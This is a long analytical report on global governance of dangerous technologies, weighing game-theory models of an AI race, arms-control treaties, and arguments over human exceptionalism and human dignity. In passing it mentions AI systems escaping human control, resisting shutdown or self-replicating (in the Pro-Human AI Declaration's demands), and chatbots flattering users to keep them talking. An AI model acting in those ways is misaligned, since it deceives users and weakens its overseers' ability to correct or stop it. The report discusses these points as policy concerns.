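# Global governance of dangerous technology: the treaty record, human exceptionalism and other obstacles

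## Dangerous technologies, global rules and the idea that humans are exceptional

The global governance of dangerous technology is the effort by states, companies and international bodies to jointly restrain technologies that none of them will readily give up alone. It usually covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and, more recently, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. It raises the questions of whether states can jointly restrain a technology they all want and fear, and whether the answer depends on how people see their own species.

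Some writers think that effective global governance of technology requires people to give up or revise human exceptionalism, the belief that humans stand apart from the rest of nature. This report calls that view the exceptionalism claim. Other writers want to base global rules on human dignity, which itself implies that humans are special. Many arms control scholars think that interests, inspection and shared standards of conduct determine whether governance works, whatever people believe about humanity's place in nature. Sceptics think global governance cannot work, or fear what it would become if it did.

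The historian Bess (2022), in *Planet in Peril*, identifies four technologies that put human survival at risk: fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI. He grades the possible harm from the loss of one city to human extinction and, at worst, the death of all life. All four also promise enormous benefits, so governments cannot simply give them up. Most are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses. The same skill with microbes that might turn algae into fuel might also produce a weapon. Bess thinks competition defeats caution because each country reasons that if it holds back, someone else will build the technology first and the country will be in the winner's power.

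People in the AI industry describe their position similarly. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that both companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

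### Governance without a world government

Global governance means the rules, institutions and habits by which states and others manage a shared problem without a world government. *Global Governance* (Benedict, 2015) defines it similarly but adds that the activity is "for the common good". That phrase is better left out, because a treaty that suits only two rivals is still governance, and its benefit to the rest of the world should be judged afterwards.

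World government is a much stronger idea than global governance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines it as all of humankind under one common political authority. Such an authority could compel a state much as a national government compels a citizen. Under global governance nobody holds that power, and if a state breaks its word, other states may protest, impose sanctions, retaliate or do nothing. The term "global governance" is fairly new. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, says that few people would have heard of it ten years earlier.

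The underlying choice is much older. In the early fourteenth century Dante argued for a single monarch over the whole earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that human beings share one purpose, to realise an intellectual potential that only they have, and that this requires a peace that a divided humanity could not keep. His argument shows that belief in human exceptionalism can support the case for global order. Hobbes, writing in 1651, saw less need for a ruler over states. He thought leagues between them were lawful, and "profitable for the time they last". In 1795 Kant proposed a federation that would secure the freedom of each member without acquiring the powers of a state. Modern arms treaties are closer to these leagues and federations than to Dante's empire.

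Much governance is unwritten. A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct that states follow partly because they think breaking it is wrong, and a taboo is a very strong norm. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the history of arms control and concluded that an agreement's legal status makes little difference to whether it succeeds. States have kept informal understandings and broken binding law, for example by using poison gas in the First World War.

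### The problem in one table

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, presents a small model of the problem. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is defined as AI that can stand in for human thought on most or all economic and military tasks. Two states each choose a careful or an accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. Getting AGI first is worth *A*, and getting it second is worth a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of getting it first. If only one accelerates, the careful state can still get it first, but with a lower probability, *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, *c*, because a rushed system endangers everyone.

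For example, suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is one in four and *c* is 1. If both states are careful, each can expect half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6. A state that races alone can expect three quarters of 10 plus a quarter of 2, minus 1, which is 7. The other two results follow in the same way. Each cell lists State 1's payoff first.

| | State 2 restrains itself | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
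| **State 1 restrains itself** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **State 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Both states would rather have mutual restraint, at 6 each, than a race, at 5 each. But State 1 does better by racing whatever State 2 does: it gets 7 instead of 6 if State 2 holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if State 2 races. The same is true for State 2, so both race and end up with 5 each instead of 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nuclear weapons fit the pattern too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that building them lowers a state's payoff by 1 and that a state that gets them before its rival can take 2 from it. A state that builds alone therefore gains 1, while two states that both build each lose 1.

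If the shared cost in the table rises from 1 to 3 and nothing else changes, mutual restraint still gives each state 6. A state that races alone gets only 5 and leaves the other with 1, while a mutual race gives each 3. A state no longer gains by racing when the other holds back, so each will restrain itself if it is sure the other will. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each be tempted to settle for a hare. In the general form of the model, states face a prisoner's dilemma when (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a trust dilemma when it is smaller. The first expression is the extra prize a state can expect from racing alone, and *c* is the harm that racing does to everyone, including the racer.

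If State 2 races, State 1 does better by racing too, at either cost. It gets 5 rather than 3 in the table, and 3 rather than 1 after the change. The difference is 2 in both cases because State 2 has already imposed the shared cost on both states, so State 1 saves nothing by holding back. A greater danger therefore removes the motive to cheat but not the fear of being cheated.

Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check whether the others comply, is therefore important. Inspectors can visit sites, as they do under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Sometimes states rely on their own intelligence services. Lamberth and Scharre note that the United States and the Soviet Union policed their first agreements on strategic missiles this way. Speed matters as well as accuracy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms and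 find that restraint becomes harder to sustain when each can hide its progress for longer. They also find a middle range of risk in which racing and restraint are both stable. In that range, the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects of the other, and the size of the danger does not decide it.

Modellers disagree about whether states competing over AI face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the systems, and the winner would face both risks too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same view, using a table in which mutual restraint gives each side a payoff of 5 and racing alone gives the racer 3. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General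 Intelligence*, instead starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth.

The disagreement is about how large the shared cost is relative to the prize, and nobody has measured either. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) put the chance that racing leads to catastrophe at 15 per cent. They take this figure from surveys of AI researchers and acknowledge that such surveys carry significant uncertainty. In their model, a state pauses even while its rival races on if the cost is high enough, an outcome that the RAND model's assumptions exclude. They add that governments act on the cost they perceive, which may differ from the true cost.

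### Three senses of human exceptionalism

Beliefs about humanity most obviously affect the table through perception. But "human exceptionalism" covers several beliefs, and they do not all change the numbers in the same direction. *Are Humans Part of the Natural World?* (Pizza and Kelemen, 2023) uses the term for a cluster of beliefs that humans are intrinsically unique, superior and influential. For questions about catastrophe, it helps to divide the idea differently, into the beliefs that humans have special moral worth, that their intelligence is unmatched and that they are safe from extinction.

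A person can hold any one of these ideas and reject another. A religious believer may expect machines to outthink people within a few years and still insist that a human life has a worth no machine can have. She keeps the idea of special moral worth but drops that of unmatched intelligence. Bess recounts that in 1942 a handful of physicists at Berkeley worked out whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. Someone may think that no other creature could have posed or solved that problem, and also see the episode as proof that human cleverness can endanger the whole species. That person keeps unmatched intelligence but drops assumed safety. A conservationist may value a human no more than any other living thing, and worry about what people will do to the planet over the next thousand years without considering whether there will be any people.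 He has given up special moral worth but kept assumed safety without noticing.

Some evidence suggests that people can accept that humans belong to nature without drawing a moral conclusion from it. Pizza and Kelemen questioned 189 American adults aged 18 to 25. Whether participants counted humans as part of nature did not predict how wrong they thought it was to harm the environment, but those who believed more strongly in human uniqueness, superiority and influence tended to think it less wrong. The sample was young, mostly college-educated and liberal-leaning, and a correlation cannot establish that this belief caused the lower concern.

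Anyone who assumes that the human species is safe will underestimate the shared harm in the table, and may see a prisoner's dilemma where there is a trust dilemma. Believing that human intelligence is unmatched could have a similar effect if it leads people to think they can control whatever they build. Believing that humans have special moral worth seems to have the opposite effect, since the more human life matters, the worse its loss would be. The claim that exceptionalism hinders global rules therefore looks most plausible when it is about safety and least plausible when it is about worth, though its defenders have more to say on both. Even a complete change of view would not by itself let one government see what is going on in another's laboratories.

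### Three treaties and three grades of success

Three agreements supply most of the historical evidence:

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968 and in force since 1970, forbids states without nuclear weapons to acquire them and forbids the five recognised nuclear powers to help them do so, but lets those five keep their arsenals while they negotiate towards disarmament.
- The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins for hostile use.
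- The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993 and in force since 1997, forbids the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and obliges members to destroy those they have.

Bess writes that efforts to rein in the technologies he discusses have failed. That sounds too harsh with these treaties in force, but much depends on what counts as failure. Lamberth and Scharre treat success in arms control as a spectrum. Three grades on it should be distinguished: agreement, when states settle on a rule; compliance, when they obey it; and effect, when the rule changes what would have happened without it.

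Agreement is the easiest to observe and the least informative. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). We can't tell from the announcement alone whether either army will keep to the agreement. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the two governments had arranged in September was only a promise to talk and so fell short of such an agreement (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

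Compliance is usually partial. Lamberth and Scharre rank the Chemical Weapons Convention among the most effective agreements, even though some states have violated it. A rule can still protect many people when some states break it.

Good compliance with a ban also does not prove that the ban changed what states did. At the start of the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities. International law forbade such bombing, so for a while Germany appeared to be complying. Lamberth and Scharre attribute his restraint to fear that Britain would reply in kind, and it ended in 1940, after German aircraft bombed central London by mistake and Britain bombed Berlin in return. They also find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable to the states giving them up. Compliance with a ban may therefore be high because its members had little use for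 the weapon anyway.

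## The case that people must give up human exceptionalism

Two separate arguments support the claim that people must give up human exceptionalism. According to the moral and ecological argument, people who think of themselves as nature's masters will never build institutions that look after the planet as a whole. According to the cognitive argument, people who believe that nothing can outthink a human being will not take seriously a machine that does. Someone can accept either argument without the other, because the first is about whether humans stand above the rest of nature and the second is about their intelligence, not their moral worth.

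### Humans as part of the planet

Blake and Gilman's *Children of a Modest Star* (2024) gives the fullest version of the moral argument. It begins with COVID-19. The virus can enter any cell whose ACE2 receptor fits its spike protein, so it threatened cats, civets and manatees as well as people. The human response cut the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 8.8 per cent in the first half of 2020. The 1918 influenza took three months to travel from Kansas to Europe, but this virus reached Europe and North America from Wuhan within three weeks. Scientists had learned a great deal about viruses since 1918, but Blake and Gilman argue that the political capacity to control a pandemic had "scarcely improved at all".

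Blake and Gilman blame the design of international institutions, which answer to their member states. None is responsible for the planet. They see an older error behind this design, the assumption that humans stand outside nature. Western science grew out of a Christian belief that God had given humans dominion over the earth, and scientists held that assumption for centuries. Scientists have since overturned it by showing that human industry alters the atmosphere and that bacteria in the human body affect mental states. Blake and Gilman call the idea of "humanity apart" "intellectually unsustainable" and "ecologically ruinous".

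*The Third Great Decentering*, Gardels's essay on the book, quotes Blake and Gilman's view that the new understanding of the planet is the third great "decentring", a change in thought that removes humans from a central place they had assumed. In the first, Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the heavens, and in the second, Darwin made humans one species among others. Blake and Gilman count the new understanding as the third because it unseats the human as "the measure and master of all things". They want governments to aim at habitability, meaning conditions in which the whole web of life can continue. They prefer this to "sustainability", which they think still treats nature as a stock of resources for people to manage.

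Blake and Gilman's proposal rests on subsidiarity, the old principle that authority should go to the smallest body able to do the job. A town can collect its own rubbish, but stabilising the climate takes a planetary institution. Under what they call planetary subsidiarity, planetary institutions would protect habitability, states would look after development and redistribution, and local governments would fit the rules to local conditions. They reject a world state. Instead, each planetary agency would deal with one problem, and experts would be central to its decisions, answering to "new forms of democratic publics" rather than to governments.

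Gardels describes the two agencies they sketch:

- The Planetary Atmospheric Steward would set hard limits on net greenhouse gas emissions. States could decide how to bear the cost but could not refuse.
- The Planetary Pandemics Agency would watch deforestation, the wildlife trade, livestock farming and heavy antibiotic use, and would try to stop diseases before they reached humans. In an emergency it could order governments to put their pandemic plans into effect, and it would lead the development and distribution of vaccines.

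These powers go well beyond global governance as states now practise it. They stop short of world government only because each agency would cover a single subject. Blake and Gilman give AI a small place in the scheme, listing it last among planetary challenges, with a "maybe". An AI agency modelled on these might set a worldwide limit on the most dangerous kinds of development and let each state decide how to stay within it. Blake and Gilman admit that governments are unlikely to adopt their proposals soon.

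Reduced to its steps, the moral argument runs:

1. Pandemics, climate change and perhaps AI need rules that bind every state.
2. Existing institutions cannot make such rules, because they answer to states.
3. People put up with those institutions because they see humans as separate from nature and in charge of it.
4. People will therefore not replace them until they stop seeing humans that way.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Blake and Gilman trace the belief in human dominion to Genesis, yet they say that the sovereign state became the dominant form of government worldwide only in the 1960s. A belief that old cannot by itself explain an arrangement that began about sixty years ago. They also say that governments designed the present system for economic cooperation and for peace between states, which explains why it is weak against pandemics without any reference to nature.

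Even a thoroughly human-centred person has good reason to want the Planetary Pandemics Agency, since much of its work is to stop people dying. Blake and Gilman could reply that prevention means caring for animals and ecosystems before any human falls ill, but people can do that purely for the sake of human health, as a farmer does when vaccinating cattle to protect those who will eat them. The requirement that governments obey the agency is a likelier obstacle than human exceptionalism.

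In *Governing the Miracle*, Nordblad (2025), a historian of ideas, argues that Blake and Gilman have not been humble enough. They want to give each agency "just enough authority" for its problem, which assumes that somebody knows where the problem begins and ends. Nordblad recalls Biosphere 2, a sealed glass structure in Arizona where eight people tried to live for two years from 1991 on what a miniature ecosystem could provide. Oxygen fell from 21 to 14 per cent of the air, and 19 of the 25 vertebrate species and all the pollinators died out. Since scientists could not manage a closed system the size of two football pitches, she doubts that they can divide the real biosphere into neat portfolios.

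She also objects to Blake and Gilman writing about humanity as "we" when about 28 per cent of the world's people lack secure access to food and the richest consume enough to threaten everyone else's living conditions. Blake and Gilman leave economic questions to national governments, but people could all agree that they are part of nature and still fight over who must consume less.

A similar view of humanity can also lead to quite different politics. In *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Katzenstein (2025) writes from a para-humanist worldview, which places humans among other beings instead of above them. He thinks an older picture, in which separate states act against a passive natural background, helps explain why scholars of world politics have paid so little attention to environmental extinction. Most of them agree that climate change is the most important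 issue facing the world, but fewer than 3 per cent of about 4,000 surveyed named it as their main research area. Yet Katzenstein also observes that the field paid far more attention to nuclear war during the Cold War. Scholars held the same older picture then, so it evidently did not stop them from taking a threat to the species seriously.

A person can give up human exceptionalism and still doubt that global rules are the answer. Katzenstein describes cities and their networks as the leading experimenters, and he expects climate policy to look nothing like top-down rule by experts or authoritarians. He does not ask for binding planetary agencies. He also reports criticism of a recent manifesto for a less state-centred and less human-centred "planetary politics". Critics said that readers could easily take it for one more call for global governance, and that humanity remains divided by race,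 class, religion and region.

### Anthropocentrism as one obstacle among three

In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) applies the moral argument directly to AI. He thinks that global governance of AI needs a global ethics, and that cultural difference, geopolitics and anthropocentrism make one hard to achieve. Cultures that put the community before the individual may see human rights, an obvious candidate for common ground, as a Western imposition. Coeckelbergh would rather find shared principles through dialogue than fix them in advance. Nationalism, war and the rivalry between the United States and China are making that dialogue harder.

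He defines anthropocentrism as the view that nothing else in the universe matters as much, ethically, as humans do. He objects that AI also affects animals and ecosystems, for example through its energy use and electronic waste, and that no major framework for AI ethics has systematically dealt with justice towards other species. He points to other traditions that do better, such as that of the Māori, who see all life as connected. The Whanganui River in New Zealand has legal personhood because of that view.

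Coeckelbergh wants a global ethics that is both "effective and morally adequate", but his three obstacles do not bear equally on these two tests. Nationalism makes rules ineffective because states refuse to agree to them or comply with them. His case against anthropocentrism is almost entirely about moral adequacy. He argues that rules that leave out animals and rivers would be worse, but it does not follow that states would break them. For example, a treaty that kept AI from killing people but did not cover its carbon footprint would be anthropocentric, and it might still be fully effective.

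### A machine that outthinks people

The cognitive argument goes back to psychoanalysis. In *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, Freud (1917) concluded that people resisted his theories because of a difficulty that was "an affective one", a matter of feeling more than of understanding. He thought modern science had humiliated humanity three times, each time by destroying a flattering belief. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans are animals, and psychoanalysis showed that the conscious self is not master of its own mind.

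AI is an obvious candidate for a fourth humiliation, since intelligence is one of the things people still take pride in as a species. *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (Cambria, Mao and colleagues, 2026) makes this case. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI runs. AI is fourth on the paper's list because the list includes Freud, whom Blake and Gilman leave out. The paper defines cognitive decentring as the displacement of humans from the top of intelligence. This requires a machine that can do intellectual work, but the machine need not be conscious.

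They expect two defensive reactions. One is denial, in which people insist that AI is a mere tool and that only humans have "real" understanding. The other is what they call catastrophic projection, in which people imagine AI as a rival super-agent and project their own fears onto it. Denial has a long history. Beginning with Alan Turing's imitation game, people have proposed one test after another to distinguish human thought, and have tended to change the standard whenever machines met it. Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* (2024) had already compared responses to AI with the stages of mourning, from denial to acceptance.

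Cambria and colleagues ask policymakers for fairly conventional measures: audits of algorithms, ethical review boards, regulatory oversight and public participation. They also want international coordination because AI systems cross borders. More unusually, they ask for measurements of how often people defer to AI when unsure, and whether people trust it too much or too little. A government could do all of this without accepting that a fourth decentring is under way. Cambria and colleagues think that acknowledging the change would help societies manage it, but they do not say that rules must wait for that acknowledgement.

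The step from wounded pride to failed governance is therefore one that a defender of the exceptionalism claim has to add:

1. AI surpasses human intelligence, or soon will, and this makes it dangerous.
2. People who take pride in unmatched human intelligence will refuse to believe it.
3. People who refuse to believe it will not support strict rules for AI.
4. Without their support, governments will not agree on such rules.

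By the end of 2026, the first half of premise 1 needs little defence. Premise 3 is the weakest, because people often want strict rules for things that have no intelligence, such as viruses and nuclear warheads. Someone who thinks AI is just an advanced calculator can still want to keep it out of weapons or away from terrorists. The premise does hold for one important kind of rule, a ban on building systems that could escape human control, because anyone who is sure that people will always outwit their machines will see no need for it.

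Premise 2 is hard to disprove, a common problem with Freud's theory. If denial and alarm both count as defences, almost any reaction confirms the diagnosis, whatever reasons people give. Katzenstein notes that Hinton is profoundly worried about the unregulated advance of AI. An unfriendly reader could use Hinton's own paper to dismiss that worry as projection.

People may also care less about ranking first than the theory assumes. Medieval Christians ranked nine orders of angels above themselves and seem to have accepted it, though angels did not compete with them for work. Galileo presented the new astronomy as raising the Earth's status, since the Earth was no longer the low place where the refuse of the universe collected. Cambria and colleagues themselves argue that human dignity need not depend on being the most intelligent.

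People may also take too long to give up human exceptionalism. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and the Inquisition tried Galileo for defending it ninety years later. If rules for AI had to wait that long, they would come too late to matter. Cambria and colleagues expect this shift to happen faster, because people use AI every day in ordinary tasks and can see what it can do without specialist knowledge.

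### AI as a new species

Li and Wu, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, write in *A Grand Global Collaboration* (2026) that the future of AI governance "depends on a conceptual shift". They say people must stop treating AI as merely a technology to regulate and start treating it as an emerging civilisation with which they must coexist.

Li and Wu start from the behaviour of AI agents. The agents pursue objectives, and Li and Wu hold that anything acting on autonomous objectives has subjective awareness. The agents also exchange data, cooperate and compete, which Li and Wu see as the beginning of a society. They fear that this society will run power grids, financial networks and military planning so well that no human alternative remains, though they do not expect it to conquer anyone. They trace the impulse to dominate AI to a Western philosophy of conquest and recommend replacing it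 with a philosophy of coexistence from classical Chinese thought.

They propose three measures. Governments should talk openly and regularly about AI. Scientists and companies should draft a "Grand AI Constitution" that would set minimum safety requirements, ban the riskiest technologies and be enforced. Human and AI societies should meet periodically in a "Human-AI Grand Convention", with humanity treating AI as "an equal subject".

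The case is weak where it claims that AI is already conscious. Li and Wu's evidence is that chatbots praise users to keep them talking and decline some requests to prevent harm. But they attribute the praise to the commercial interests of the companies that build the chatbots, which suggests that the goal of keeping users talking belongs to the companies. Katzenstein is open to the idea that machines may one day have minds, but he sees no sign that computers are conscious in the sense of having feelings and an experience of themselves.

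Most of the programme does not depend on that claim. Li and Wu cite the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent for dialogue. The two countries kept open lines of communication about nuclear weapons, which did not require them to regard the weapons as a civilisation. Li and Wu also write that their constitution "need not resolve every disagreement about AI's ultimate potential", so governments that see AI as a tool could sign it. Only the convention requires the conceptual shift, and it is the hardest of the three to imagine, since nobody knows who would represent systems that rival companies build and run.

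### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

The claim is that people must give up human exceptionalism for governance to be effective, so a single clear case of effective governance without that change of view would refute it. This is why the history of the weapons treaties matters so much. Whether the change of view would be enough to bring about effective governance is a separate question.

Of these writers, only Li and Wu say explicitly that people must give up human exceptionalism. Blake and Gilman come close, because they base their case for new institutions on humanity's place in nature, but they count people who work within the present system as allies. Coeckelbergh holds that an adequate ethics requires the change. Cambria and colleagues and Katzenstein mostly describe a change in how people understand themselves. Freud was explaining why people resisted a theory and was not proposing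 rules.

Coeckelbergh even offers an approach that doesn't require the change. If moral arguments don't move politicians, he suggests, an argument from Hobbes still may. Unrestrained rivalry leaves every state worse off, so each has reason to accept some limits in order to survive. States would then agree to a "global AI contract" with a few minimal rules out of practical calculation, without any moral convergence. He adds that the same reasoning could extend to a global authority over AI.

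He offers this contract as an answer to nationalism, though he still thinks much success is unlikely without political and ideological change. But the contract depends on people caring a great deal about human survival, and it doesn't require anyone to think less of humanity. States would still have to trust or check one another, which is a problem of evidence and enforcement. If such a contract can work, the necessity claim is false.

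Satellites, sensors and computers now let people see the planet as a single system, but Gardels points out that this knowledge has not given them a shared identity. Politics and culture draw on emotion and loyalty to one's own kind, and closer contact can sharpen the differences between groups. Climate and pandemics, the two problems for which Blake and Gilman design agencies, are among the most divisive. An agency that could overrule states would need legitimacy, which in Gardels's account comes from a shared worldview, the consent of the governed and accountability. Scientific understanding of the planet does not create any of these by itself.

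Gardels is a friendly critic of Blake and Gilman. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, the think tank that employs them, and praises their book for helping to build the worldview he thinks must come first. So he too thinks a shared worldview is necessary, but his claim is looser, because people might unite around a story that has nothing to do with humanity's humble place in nature.

Gardels's own historical parallel is the Progressive Era in the United States. Around 1900, reformers gave citizens referendums and ballot initiatives while handing the regulation of railways, banks and utilities to expert commissions. In his account, they did this without changing anyone's view of the human species. But they had a nation to work in, and Gardels finds no planetary equivalent.

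It is easier to defend the weaker claim that giving up human exceptionalism would help with some rules, because people who stopped overrating their control over machines would see more reason for restraint. Even this is uncertain for AI, because the belief that leads people to fear it also leads them to want it. Katzenstein quotes a Silicon Valley chief executive who called AI "the greatest force for economic empowerment" and also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from it should be a global priority.

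The RAND model of two states racing for AGI illustrates the difficulty. Raising the shared cost of a race from 1 to 3 turned the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Suppose the change of mind that raises this cost also raises the value of getting AGI first from 10 to 18, with everything else unchanged. Mutual restraint is then worth 10 to each state, but racing alone is worth 11. If the rival races, racing is worth 7 and holding back is worth 3. Each state therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both take the danger more seriously than they did at the start.

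## The case that global rules should rest on human dignity

Many people who fear the same technologies reach the opposite conclusion about human exceptionalism. They think belief in the special worth of every human being is the best available ground for global rules, and that weakening this belief would remove the main reason to hold a dangerous technology back. They call this worth dignity, and believe all people have it equally, simply by being human, however clever or useful they are.

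### The papal version

Pope Leo XIV set out the religious form of the argument in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching, dated 15 May 2026. He writes that "so-called artificial intelligences" have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love, work or friendship mean. None of these differences concerns intelligence, so a machine could outdo every living mathematician and still lack a body, feelings and this kind of understanding.

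On 30 October 2026, Leo XIV applied the encyclical to policy in an address to AI researchers at the Vatican. In the address, published as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he called machines tools and rejected proposals to give them rights or legal personhood. He argued that personhood would obscure human responsibility and leave anyone harmed by an AI system to confront "a faceless entity". He wanted humans to keep effective oversight of every decision about life, freedom and the use of force, and urged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

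He called the last of his five points perhaps the most urgent. He said people already know many of the right principles for AI but lack institutions to apply them, above all "effective international institutions that can safeguard the global common good". These would need shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for harm. Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, endorses all five points. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who attended the meeting, drew on the study of human and animal intelligence in his own remarks there and made no appeal to doctrine.

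Leo firmly believes in human exceptionalism, at least about moral worth, and he wants more global governance than most governments do. So the belief does not by itself turn people against global rules. But his address is little evidence of whether states would obey those rules.

He also told the scientists that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. In the RAND model of the race to AGI, adopting that view amounts to lowering the prize, which is the value each government places on getting AGI first. If both governments lower it from 10 to 5 and the other original numbers stay the same, mutual restraint is worth 3.5 to each state and racing alone is worth 3.25. Neither then gains by racing while the other holds back, even though the shared cost is still 1. A firm view of what the technology is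 for could therefore lower the prize directly, whereas greater fear of AI might raise it along with the cost.

Both governments would have to change their minds, because one that still valued the prize at 10 would race whatever its rival did. The rival would then do better by racing too, getting 2.5 instead of 1.75.

### Dignity without theology

The older, secular form of this case appears in the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948 with 48 states in favour, none against and eight abstaining. Its preamble describes recognition of the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family as the foundation of freedom, justice and peace. Article 1 states that all human beings are born "free and equal in dignity and rights" and are "endowed with reason and conscience". The drafters did not say where this dignity comes from. The philosopher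 Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's parallel inquiry into human rights, often recalled that people of opposed beliefs could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) extends this approach to AI. It makes human dignity a standard for assessing AI technologies and gives governments a basis for "accepting or rejecting" them. Its provisions are close to Leo's: governments should not give AI systems legal personality, and as a rule humans should not hand life-and-death decisions to them. All 193 member states adopted it, and UNESCO describes human rights and dignity as its cornerstone.

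That is an impressive level of agreement, but the recommendation is not binding. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was outside UNESCO at the time. The text also includes a reassurance that dealing with risks "should not hamper innovation and development", which a government racing to develop AI could quote in its own defence.

The Swiss Catholic theologian Hans Küng looked for something narrower that the religions themselves could accept. He drafted the *Declaration Toward a Global Ethic*, which the Parliament of the World's Religions endorsed in Chicago in 1993. It starts from the golden rule and the demand that every human being be treated humanely. From these Küng derived four commitments: non-violence, a just economic order, truthfulness, and equal rights between men and women. He wanted the religions to agree on a minimum of shared values without merging or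 replacing their fuller moral teachings. This narrow scope is useful for arms control because a government can agree that it should not kill another country's civilians without adopting that country's way of life.

Jamie Metzl, an American writer on biotechnology and a former official of the US National Security Council, makes a more political appeal to common humanity. He argues that each state has a government to look after its own interests, but no comparable body looks after the interests people share as a species. In 2020 he helped found OneShared.World, a movement whose "Declaration of Interdependence" asks people to recognise those shared interests and press their leaders to act on them. His argument resembles Blake and Gilman's complaint that no institution is responsible for the planet, but he asks people to extend their loyalty to all humans and doesn't require them to think less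 of humanity.

### A campaign with unlikely allies

In January 2026 activists, religious leaders and researchers met in New Orleans to draft a statement for a mass campaign. The statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), appeared on 4 March. Hardin (2026) announced it in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Hardin described a coalition of faith groups, conservative media figures, trade unions and progressive organisations.

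The list of signatories supports his claim. It includes Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader signed, as did the presidents of the National Association of Evangelicals and the American Federation of Teachers. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists in AI, are also on the list.

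Their demands go well beyond general respect for dignity:

- a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it
- an off-switch for powerful systems, and no designs that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction
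- no legal personhood for AI
- legal liability for developers, with criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm
- testing of chatbots before release, and a ban on exploiting children's emotional attachment to them

The statement shows that people who agree on little else can agree that AI should serve humanity. The agreement is looser on details. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that some provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration before they could become policy. The statement also does not propose a treaty or an international body. If the United States alone prohibited superintelligence, it would be like the state in the RAND table that restrains itself while its rival races.

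The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of 1,004 likely US voters questioned in February wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone had proved it safe. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, which left little room for reservations about the drawbacks of a ban, and the institute was campaigning for one of the answers.

The religious and campaign versions are also more closely linked than they look. The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored Leo's October meeting, according to the Associated Press in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). Russell and Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, spoke there earlier that day, and both had signed the Declaration. Their agreement with the Vatican reflects a deliberate alliance, which may matter more politically than a coincidence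 of views would.

### The argument and its weakest step

Put together, the argument runs:

1. Every human being has an equal worth that does not depend on intelligence, usefulness or nationality.
2. No government or company may therefore gamble with people's lives for its own advantage, or leave a decision to kill to a machine.
3. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI endanger people in every country, so this duty does not stop at borders.
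4. States can fulfil the duty only through common rules and institutions that apply them.
5. People who stop believing in the special worth of humans will lose their reason to accept such rules.

The first four steps make a good case for having rules, but the fifth goes too far. Coeckelbergh's contract between states that fear for their survival does not depend on a doctrine of human worth. Someone who values a whale as highly as a person also has good reason to prevent a nuclear war, which would kill both.

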